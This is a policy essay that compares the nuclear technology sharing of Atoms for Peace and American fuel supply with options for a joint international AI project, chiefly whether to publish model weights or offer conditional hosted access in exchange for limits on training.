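India obtained its bomb material from a reactor that Canada had supplied for research. In 1956 Canada agreed to build the 40-megawatt reactor near Bombay, and India promised to use it and its products only for peaceful purposes, but the agreement did not provide for inspections. India made a similar promise when the United States sold it about 21 tons of heavy water for the reactor. Heavy water slows neutrons, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. The reactor, named CIRUS, started up in 1960.

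Natural uranium mattered because India could make the fuel itself and never needed enriched uranium from a foreign supplier. By the mid-1960s India had also built a plant to separate plutonium from the used fuel, using a chemical process that other countries had already published and help from an American engineering firm. More than 1,000 Indian scientists and engineers trained at American facilities between 1955 and 1974.

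In 1971 Canada's prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, told Indira Gandhi that Canada would treat any nuclear explosion as a breach of the agreement. India did not accept this interpretation. On 18 May 1974 it exploded a device containing plutonium from CIRUS and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description had some basis, since the United States had itself spent years studying the use of nuclear explosions to dig canals and release natural gas.

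Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporting countries began meeting in London to agree on common rules, forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 Congress barred nuclear trade with countries other than the NPT's five recognised nuclear powers unless they accepted inspection of all their nuclear facilities. When President George W. Bush promised to seek an exception for India, analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2005) argued that it would damage efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. India got the exception in 2008 and kept its nuclear weapons.

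India might have carried out a nuclear test without foreign help, though later. It designed and built a larger plutonium-producing reactor, Dhruva, which started up in 1985, eleven years after its 1974 test. But its engineers had CIRUS to learn from, so we can't tell from Dhruva how long India would have taken without it.

### Did help lead to bombs?

One country's example shows only that civilian nuclear help can contribute to a weapons program. Political scientists have therefore compared countries that received help with those that didn't. They disagree largely because they count different things as help.

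Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, used the broadest definition of nuclear help. He studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries, signed from 1950 to 2000, using a list maintained by the political scientist James Keeley. Countries that received help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk, and Fuhrmann concluded that no form of nuclear help is "proliferation-proof".

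However, suppliers do not pick their partners at random. Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, another article based on the same agreements, found that suppliers favour allies, the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies, other democracies. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier has a reason to want a bomb whether or not it gets help. Some governments may also sign civilian agreements because they already want weapons. Statistical controls for rivalries and alliances deal with part of this problem, but they can't measure what a government privately intends.

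Kroenig counted only "sensitive" help: bomb designs, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium. He found 12 recipients among 156 countries between 1945 and 2000. After adjusting for wealth, industry, security and politics, receiving such help multiplied the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by about eight. The standard error implies a range from about two to 28. The range is wide because only nine countries acquired the bomb in those years, and only three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive help.

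To deal with selection, Kroenig also matched recipients with similar countries that had received nothing, and the estimate rose to more than 13 times the risk. But matching can only account for what researchers can observe, such as income or having a rival. When he looked only at countries that already had weapons programmes, which removes some of the difference in motive, the estimate fell to a little over four times the risk. That is probably the fairer comparison, although the estimate ranges from barely above one to 17.

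The IAEA itself provides equipment, training and expert advice. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied this technical cooperation in 2014 and found that countries receiving help with the fuel cycle, the chain of plants that make and reprocess reactor fuel, were more likely to seek weapons. The way countries were selected for aid could bias this result in either direction. Some of the aid appears to reward concessions on nuclear weapons, so recipients may have been less likely to seek weapons afterward, but they must also have raised concern about their nuclear plans before they had concessions to offer.

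Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, examined only power reactors, using one observation per country per year from 1954 to 2000. Readers can calculate the number of new weapons programmes from the rates.

| Status in a given year | Observations | Weapons programmes started | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor running or under construction | 780 | 4 | 0.51% |
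| Neither | 5,418 | 11 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 1 | 0.17% |
| None running | 5,606 | 14 | 0.25% |

Reactors look dangerous in the upper half of the table but harmless in the lower half, and the difference comes from three countries that were still building reactors. One of them is Iran, where the war with Iraq had already stopped the reactor project when the weapons programme began. Without Iran, the gap in the upper half is no longer close to statistically significant.

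After adjusting for wealth and industry, Miller estimated that having a reactor running or under construction raised a country's odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40 per cent, but could not distinguish the effect from zero. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that already had weapons programmes, four of the nine with power reactors got the bomb, a similar rate to the three of eight without them. This comparison is fragile, because classifying North Korea differently would change the counts to five of ten and two of seven.

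Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build. He argues that they also bring foreign inspectors and intelligence agencies, and make a country depend on imported fuel that sanctions could cut off. A government that wants a bomb may prefer to avoid that scrutiny and dependence. In 1983 the CIA wrote that Iraq's chances of getting a bomb depended critically on buying a large reactor from abroad. Iraq later developed enrichment largely in secret.

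Selection could also make reactors look less likely to lead to weapons than they are. If suppliers refused to build them for governments they suspected of wanting a bomb, the countries that got reactors would be those least likely to seek one. Hymans (2011) goes further than Miller and argues that civilian cooperation may often have held back developing countries' capacity to build weapons. For example, a foreign partnership gives a weak laboratory's best scientists contacts abroad, and some of those scientists leave.

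Fuhrmann, Kroenig and Miller can all be right, because they measured different things. The bomb-making plants that Kroenig counted look dangerous, and the power reactors that Miller counted look much less so. India's research reactor, the best-known failure of Atoms for Peace, counts against the programme only in Fuhrmann's data, because Kroenig excludes research reactors from sensitive help and Miller excludes them from energy programmes.

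### Cheap fuel and the plants Europe didn't build

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that most easily sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent, and a bomb needs about 90. Most of the work of enriching uranium to bomb grade is done by the time it reaches reactor grade, and a plant that makes reactor fuel can be modified to make bomb material. The United States therefore had a security reason to supply other countries with enriched uranium, so that they would be less likely to build their own plants.

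During the early Cold War, the United States had built three enormous enrichment plants, in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio, to make material for weapons. Once its arsenal needed less, it could sell the spare capacity at a price no newcomer could match. A joint project that has already paid to train its older models would be in a similar position.

The policy had an early success in discouraging a European enrichment plant. In 1956 and 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg were negotiating Euratom, their shared nuclear organisation, and considered building an enrichment plant together. In November 1956 the United States published fuel prices well below the likely cost of making fuel in Europe. The next year the six governments sent three senior officials to Washington, who returned with assurances of ample supply, and the governments dropped the joint plant.

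Cheap fuel could meet only France's civilian needs. France also wanted uranium for bombs, and the Americans would not sell it any for that purpose, so it built its own plant at Pierrelatte, which produced weapons-grade uranium from 1967.

Sweden is a better example of displacement. In the 1950s it planned heavy-water reactors running on Swedish uranium, which would also have given it plutonium for a bomb. American fuel and reactor designs were cheaper, and Swedish utilities ordered light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium. The government had dropped its weapons plans by 1968, and the last heavy-water power project ended in 1970. Domestic opposition to the bomb and its cost also contributed to the decision to drop the weapons plans.

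Cheap fuel did much less to stop research. Through the 1960s, small teams in Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany kept working on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning cylinder that separates heavier uranium atoms from lighter ones. It was expected to use about a tenth of the electricity of the American method. In 1960 Washington persuaded the Dutch and German governments to keep the work secret but did not persuade them to stop, so they had a design when they wanted a plant.

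### Why Europe built its own in the end

The dates support only part of the common account that the Europeans built enrichment plants because American supply became unreliable in the 1970s.

| Date | American supply | European enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| 1956–57 | Low prices and assurances of supply | The six Euratom countries drop their joint plant |
| March 1970 | Customers can still order as they need | Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany sign the Treaty of Almelo, which leads to Urenco |
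| January 1973 | Customers must commit about eight years ahead | |
| November 1973 | | France and its partners form Eurodif |
| July 1974 | Washington stops taking new orders | |
| Late 1970s | A 1978 law adds conditions to existing agreements | Urenco's first commercial plants and Eurodif's plant start up |

Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to build centrifuge plants together more than four years before the United States stopped taking new orders for fuel. They expected demand for fuel to grow quickly and did not want to buy it all from one foreign government. They also thought they could make money, since centrifuges would be cheaper to run. Britain hoped that joint projects would help it enter the European Community, and sharing control made it easier for West Germany to enrich uranium without frightening its neighbours.

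Eurodif fits the common account better. France set it up with Italy, Spain, Belgium and Sweden after the Americans tightened their terms and a few weeks into the oil crisis. But France also wanted to sell a technology it had mastered at Pierrelatte, and had been looking for partners before 1973. Eurodif's plant at Tricastin began production in 1979 and could eventually supply about ninety large reactors.

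The United States stopped taking new enrichment orders because its existing plants had sold all their capacity. The Nixon administration wanted private companies to build the next plant, but they would not do so without guarantees that Congress was slow to give. Dozens of foreign reactors were left with contracts that Washington might not honour. This brought customers to Urenco and Eurodif, though it was not why they were created. A joint AI project would risk losing users to rivals in the same way if its members quarrelled over a release just as outsiders were looking for an alternative.

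Brazil reacted more directly than Europe. Its fuel orders for two reactors were among the contracts now in doubt, and in June 1975 it signed a deal with West Germany for reactors, enrichment and plutonium separation. The United States objected, and Miller counts Brazil among the cases where it at least partly succeeded in blocking the technology or adding safeguards. The German enrichment method never became practical, and Brazil's navy secretly developed its own centrifuges.

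The European plants also spread enrichment further than their owners intended. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked from 1972 to 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that served Urenco's Dutch partner. He took centrifuge designs home, and Pakistan used them to enrich uranium for its bombs. Kroenig lists Iran, Libya and North Korea as later recipients of Pakistani enrichment technology. If the Americans had kept Europe's enrichment business in 1970, Khan would have had no Dutch plant to learn from. Pakistan might have found another route, since China was also willing to help.

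### Using the supply as a lever

American officials wanted fuel sales to give them influence over other countries as well as to keep competitors out of the business. In a 1957 report quoted by Miller, the National Security Council expected American pre-eminence in civilian nuclear technology to make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. A 1974 government study listed "dependence on external supply" among the sources of American influence.

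Threatening to withdraw civilian nuclear support sometimes worked. In the mid-1970s South Korea, which was pursuing nuclear weapons, wanted to buy a plutonium separation plant from France. The United States threatened to end its support for South Korea's civilian reactors, and South Korea cancelled the purchase. It had a lot to lose because it planned to build reactors and had no domestic fuel.

But each time a supplier used fuel as leverage, other customers had a reason to depend on suppliers less. The 1978 law required countries with existing agreements to accept stricter terms, and the United States briefly held up fuel for the European Community while the two sides argued. Canada had already stopped uranium shipments to the Community for most of 1977. Argentina, whose research reactors had used American fuel, began a secret enrichment project in 1978 and announced it in 1983. Iran had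 bought a share in Eurodif under the Shah but received no enriched uranium from the plant after the 1979 revolution. Its officials later cited this to defend their own enrichment programme.

These two aims are hard to combine, because the supplier must convince a customer that the fuel will always come if it is to give up its own plant, but that the fuel might stop if it is to behave as the supplier wants. South Korea gave in during the 1970s, when it had few other sources of fuel, but customers in Europe could soon buy from Urenco, Eurodif and the Soviet Union.

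### How much did cheap fuel displace?

After the Euratom plan ended in 1957, western Europe had no joint civilian enrichment project until the Treaty of Almelo 13 years later, and none produced fuel commercially for about 20 years. Cheap American fuel cannot explain the whole delay, because Europe had few light-water reactors before the late 1960s and a large plant would have had few customers whatever Washington charged. Since nobody can observe Europe without American fuel, 13 years is best treated as an upper limit on how long the policy delayed the decision.

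The larger effect may have been on countries that never came close to building an enrichment plant. Miller counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes. More than half, including Sweden, Switzerland, Finland, Spain and South Korea, have never run an enrichment plant on their own soil. Some, such as Canada, chose reactors that run on natural uranium, and several eastern European countries bought their fuel from Moscow. For the rest, building a plant would have cost far more than importing fuel, and competition between suppliers has made buying safer than it was in 1974. Urenco and Eurodif ended the American near-monopoly and probably helped to keep other countries out of enrichment.

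That complicates the lesson for a joint project trying to become the only source of strong free models. Governments that disliked depending on Washington could buy from Europe or the Soviet Union instead of building their own plants, much as Singapore can switch between free models.

Later American governments tried to get the same result by agreement. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes revived proposals to guarantee fuel to countries that do without enrichment or reprocessing plants. In 2004 George W. Bush asked the main exporters to stop selling enrichment and reprocessing technology to any country that did not already have it, but they could not agree, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2017). The Obama administration then tried to make some civilian agreements depend on the partner renouncing both technologies. Jordan refused. The United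 Arab Emirates accepted in 2009 and Taiwan a few years later, but neither had an enrichment plant to give up.

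## Would conditional access work better than published weights?

The Obama administration asked some of its nuclear partners to give up fuel-making technology in return for American cooperation. A joint AI project could ask for a similar promise. It would keep its models on its own servers, sell access to other countries, and cut off any country that trained a frontier model without permission. A better hosted model could still draw customers away from outside developers, and control over access would give the project leverage with their governments.

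### What "Intelsat for AGI" offers non-members

MacAskill's draft treaty, published by Forethought, sets out such a bargain. A country outside the project is in good standing if it has verifiably not tried to train a model above 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not launched cyberattacks or other aggression against members. It would get four things in return:

- cheap but restricted access to the models that the project chose to offer, on the project's servers
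- the right to trade in AI products
- promises that nobody would use the project's AI to violate its sovereignty, and that it would get a fair share of newly valuable resources
- a share of the 10 per cent of the project's equity reserved for countries in good standing.

The members would exclude every other country from AI-related trade. MacAskill hopes these terms would persuade outsiders to follow minimum safety standards even if they did not want to join.

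The equity is worth less than it sounds. Countries would divide half of the 10 per cent equally and the other half by population. If all 184 UN members outside the nine founders qualified, India and China would each hold about 1 per cent of the project and France about 0.07 per cent. On a profit of $100 billion a year, China would receive about $1 billion and France about $73 million. That is roughly a fiftieth of what South Korea plans to put into its frontier programme. China is unlikely to give up frontier AI for $1 billion a year, so the offer depends mainly on access, trade and the security promises.

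The training limit is also high. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train R1 and OpenAI about 5 × 10^24 for the larger gpt-oss model. MacAskill's limit is at least 200 times higher, so a developer working at that scale could continue while its country stayed in good standing.

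Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an international agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban AI training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it above 10^22. They chose low limits because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because equally capable models can be trained with less and less computing as methods improve. Countries that joined could receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and holdouts could face sanctions.

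Published weights would weaken either limit. A country could download a strong model, spend 10^25 FLOP improving it and stay well below MacAskill's threshold, unless the treaty also counted the computation used to train the original.

### The three offers compared

| | Published weights | Hosted access on conditions | Atoms for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the recipient get? | A permanent copy of an older model | Use of a model, possibly a newer one, on the project's servers | Research reactors, training and reactor fuel |
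| What does the supplier ask? | Nothing that it can enforce | No training above a threshold and no attacks on members | Peaceful use and, increasingly, inspections |
| Can the supplier watch how the recipient uses it? | No | Yes, but it can't see the recipient's own training | Partly, because early inspectors saw only what governments put under supervision |
| Can the supplier stop? | It can only withhold later models | Yes, within hours | It could stop fuel but not take back knowledge |
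| What can the recipient build? | Modified copies and stronger models | Applications, or an imitation trained on the model's answers | A civilian industry and, in India's case, a bomb |

Hosted access is most like the fuel that the United States sold. Reactor customers had to come back when their fuel ran out, and hosted customers have to come back for every answer. Published weights are more like the research that scientists presented in Geneva in 1955, which nobody could take back. LawAI, in an argument for sharing models between the United States and China, points out that anyone can copy a model endlessly at no cost. Sharing with one more country is therefore cheap, but a supplier that has published a model cannot ration it.

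The project could not learn whether a country was training its own model by monitoring its use of a hosted one. Israel's American-supplied research reactor was open to inspection while France was helping Israel build the reactor at Dimona. To enforce the 10^27 limit, the project would need to know where a country's chips were and how it was using them, which is a separate and much harder job than running a hosted service.

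### Why published weights buy no promise

Publishing a model gives governments less reason to accept the project's terms, because they can download it even if they refuse and keep training their own. The licence could include a promise not to train frontier models, but the project could not take the weights back from a government that broke that promise. Published weights can therefore restrain outsiders only through the market, by drawing away their customers and investors.

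Published weights can also make refusing more attractive. The government in the earlier example values its own frontier model at $20 billion, would spend $5 billion on it and has a 40 per cent chance of success, so it expects to gain $3 billion if it refuses the project's terms and trains. If the project publishes a model that provides $5 billion of the $20 billion, the government keeps that whatever it decides, and training adds an expected $1 billion. Refusing is then worth $6 billion, so the project has to offer twice as much for the same promise.

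Other developers' free models have the same effect. In April 2026, while access to Claude Mythos was still restricted, DeepSeek published its V4 models under a permissive licence. ORF Middle East calls the release part of a Chinese "counter-offer". Such models would already be available when a joint project began negotiating, so its own release would increase what it had to offer in return for a promise only if the released models were better.

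*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe 2024) proposes that the United States and its democratic allies make three linked commitments. They would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of safe AI, and prevent non-members from undermining the first two. Sharing benefits would compensate countries for accepting regulation. Recipients could choose from subsidised access to models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training for their own experts, and cash.

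O'Keefe warns that a recipient could take computing hardware or model weights and then leave the agreement, so the benefits must be "robust to their defection". Published weights don't meet this condition, because a country can download and keep them without ever joining. Hosted access does, since a country that leaves loses the model and keeps only what it learned from the answers.

The penalty in O'Keefe's plan is losing access to chips and data centres. He notes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain. Control over chips would also give a joint project some leverage over countries that had downloaded its weights. MacAskill's draft gives only members the right to buy chips as good as Nvidia's H100, and a model the size of Kimi K3 needs many of them. A non-member could therefore have a large model's weights but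 be unable to run it well. Restricting chips would then undermine much of the purpose of the release, because a free model that few outsiders can run would displace few outside developers.

### The fear of being cut off

The best argument for published weights is that a supplier can quickly withdraw a hosted model, as governments have recently seen. Anthropic received the order of 12 June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. and announced the shutdown the same day. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. The order also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees.

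The company understood that officials were worried about one technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards, which had been used in a demonstration to find a few minor, already known flaws. If that is right, hundreds of millions of people lost a service over something other public models could do.

Anthropic announced on 30 June, 18 days after the order, that the US government had relaxed the controls. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had been working with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Washington also asked OpenAI to offer its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners at first.

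Allies spent those weeks asking for exceptions. A few days after the order, government representatives at the G7 summit in France discussed with Lutnick a plan to give "trusted partners" access to the best American models. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* quotes a diplomat who said the partners could be countries or companies. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described a "trusted partner" programme that gave companies the most advanced models before their public release, but outsiders were confused about how it worked.

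The supplier can also add conditions later. In 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. In August 2026 Reuters obtained a draft American letter warning that countries could not belong to both Pax Silica and rival initiatives (*US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, The Jerusalem Post). The obvious target was a Chinese-led organisation with 29 founding members, but Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) points out that the draft never named China and that its wording could also cover allies' independent projects. Reuters could not establish whether Washington would send the letter. Still, a government that accepted hosted access in return for limiting its training might later have to choose its other partners to suit the supplier.

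A downloaded model keeps working through all of this, and the supplier doesn't see what users type. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that the policy has lost it some goodwill. OpenAI offered its open models to governments in 2025 partly because some institutions cannot send data abroad or use anybody else's cloud. A hospital or a tax office may prefer a weaker model on its own machines to a stronger one on someone else's.

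This protection has limits. Japan's Noetra initiative, which is building models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, so it will depend on American export policy whatever models it runs. Chatham House says that relying on foreign open models such as Llama and DeepSeek's may still be a form of dependence. A government can keep its services running on an old copy, but it still needs someone to supply newer models.

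Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* expects countries to secure access to foreign models while keeping domestic models, or modified foreign open ones, in case they lose that access. If that is right, many governments would accept hosted access but would not stop building alternatives in return. MacAskill's threshold is high enough to let them do both, but a limit as low as Scher and colleagues' would make them choose between them.

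### Who would hold the supplier to its promises?

Most proposals for sharing the benefits of AI focus on the risk that recipients will cheat, but suppliers can cheat too. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sorts the proposals into three types: sharing the resources needed to build AI, access to models, and money. It argues that recipients would doubt all such promises because no court can easily enforce them. Rich countries have long accepted a UN target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income as aid, but only five of 31 met it in 2023.

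Dennis and colleagues also describe how a fair bargain can become coercive. Once a country relies on a foreign model for its public services, the supplier can threaten to withdraw it unless the country changes some unrelated policy. An advocate of conditional access might reply that this dependence makes countries keep their promises, but governments can see it coming, and the project most needs promises from those with the money to build their own models.

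If the project subsidised access mainly to buy restraint, the money would go to the wrong countries. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, moderate monthly use of a leading model cost about $18, or 9 per cent of monthly income per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Subsidised access would help people in Ethiopia a great deal but would buy no restraint, because Ethiopia is not close to training a frontier model. A project that wanted restraint would spend more on France, which is more likely to train one.

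Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) expect something similar in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, arguing that competition between the United States and China will shape who gets what, and that "sharing" may create dependence. They draw a comparison with global health, where poorer countries supply genetic samples to researchers but usually don't receive the resulting products, such as those for pandemics. They suggest that countries with bargaining power, such as India with its huge market, should demand their own terms.

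A formal agreement could address some of these fears. Chatham House recommends that countries relying on one superpower put in writing what each side owes, what access they are guaranteed, how the supplier will treat their data and when it may suspend the service. The June order gave Anthropic's foreign customers no such terms.

MacAskill's design gives non-members some protection against losing access. Deciding whether a non-member is in good standing takes the same majorities as releasing a model's weights, so the United States could not revoke a country's standing alone. But if a country lost its standing unfairly, the United States could block its reinstatement.

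The hardware is a weaker point. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States, where the US government could order it to stop serving foreigners, as it ordered Anthropic to do. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to kill switches in the data centres, intended to stop the United States from taking over the project. Unless several governments had to agree before using a switch, a single founding country could interrupt the service for every customer in the world.

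### Hosting the best models and publishing old ones

The project could offer both by hosting its strong models and publishing only those well behind them. OpenAI already does something similar with gpt-oss, although it does not ask governments to stop training in return, and it calls the choice between open and closed a false one. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that developers should not publish some highly capable models "at least not initially", which leaves room for publishing them later.

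Publishing old weights can make a government more or less likely to give up training in exchange for hosted access, depending on how much better the hosted model is. For the government in the earlier example, refusing is worth $3 billion, or $6 billion once the project has published a model worth $5 billion to it. If it accepts, it might lose access before getting any use out of it. It would then still have the $5 billion model if the weights had been published, and nothing otherwise.

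| Value of hosted access if it lasts | Accepts without published weights if the risk of losing access is below | Accepts with published weights if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| $6.5 billion | 54% | 33% |
| $9 billion | 67% | 75% |

If the hosted model is only slightly better than the published one, publishing makes the government less willing to sign. If the hosted model is much better, publishing makes the government slightly more willing, because the weights insure it against being cut off. This gain is easily lost. For example, if the published weights also raised the government's chance of building its own model from 40 to 50 per cent, the government would accept the $9 billion service only if the risk were below 38 per cent. Old weights work as insurance only if they can keep a ministry running without giving a rival laboratory a useful start.

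Releasing older weights would displace few outside developers, because their best open model is only about three months behind the frontier. The project would have to displace them through its hosted service instead.

Conditional access might displace outside developers quite well. The project could host its newest model without shortening the time defenders have to prepare for copies that nobody can monitor, and its rivals would get no weights to start from. Rivals could still distil the hosted model, but the project could see suspicious use and stop it.

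Price would matter more than with published weights, because the project would pay for the computing. Handling as much traffic as Fireworks does, at the average price of open models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, would cost about $3.4 billion a year. A stronger model would probably cost more to run, and a low price would attract more use. But $3.4 billion is similar to what South Korea alone plans to spend on its frontier programme, so nine governments could afford it.

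Customers that need to run a model on their own machines would stay with outside developers, as would customers in any country that blocked the project's servers or that the project cut off. If China refused the terms and lost access, Moonshot and Zhipu would not have to compete with the project in their home market. A penalty meant to punish China's government would then protect the companies the project was trying to displace. American nuclear fuel policy had a similar effect in the 1970s, when customers who could no longer rely on the United States turned to Urenco and Eurodif.

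The project could avoid some of this by making different offers to companies and governments. It could sell an ordinary hosted service to businesses everywhere, including in countries that had refused its terms, and reserve its strongest models, equity and the right to buy chips for governments that accepted limits on training. Governments would then lose less by refusing, which would weaken the project's bargaining position. Accepting that may be worthwhile in China's case, because its government would probably refuse anyway and its startups are the developers most exposed to competition.

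Governments that fear losing access also have an option between a model hosted abroad and one with published weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers an allied project that either gives partner states direct access or transfers the model to a licensed host on their territory. With a local host, data would stay in the country, and the supplier could not end the service by switching off a server elsewhere.

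But the partner's government could seize the weights, which is the kind of defection O'Keefe warns about. A local host doesn't remove dependence either. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, find that most products sold as "sovereign" AI are built on foreign foundations, and that those from large technology companies often rearrange a customer's dependence instead of ending it.

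The project could also offer insurance by having a neutral custodian keep an encrypted copy of an older model for each country in good standing. The custodian would deliver the copy if the project cut that country off without following the agreed procedure, and no one else could download the weights. It would have to be a state or institution that both sides trusted and that Washington could not easily pressure, and it would have to protect the weights as well as the project did. It would also have to judge whether the project had broken its promise or had justifiably expelled the country, and the two sides would almost certainly disagree about that.
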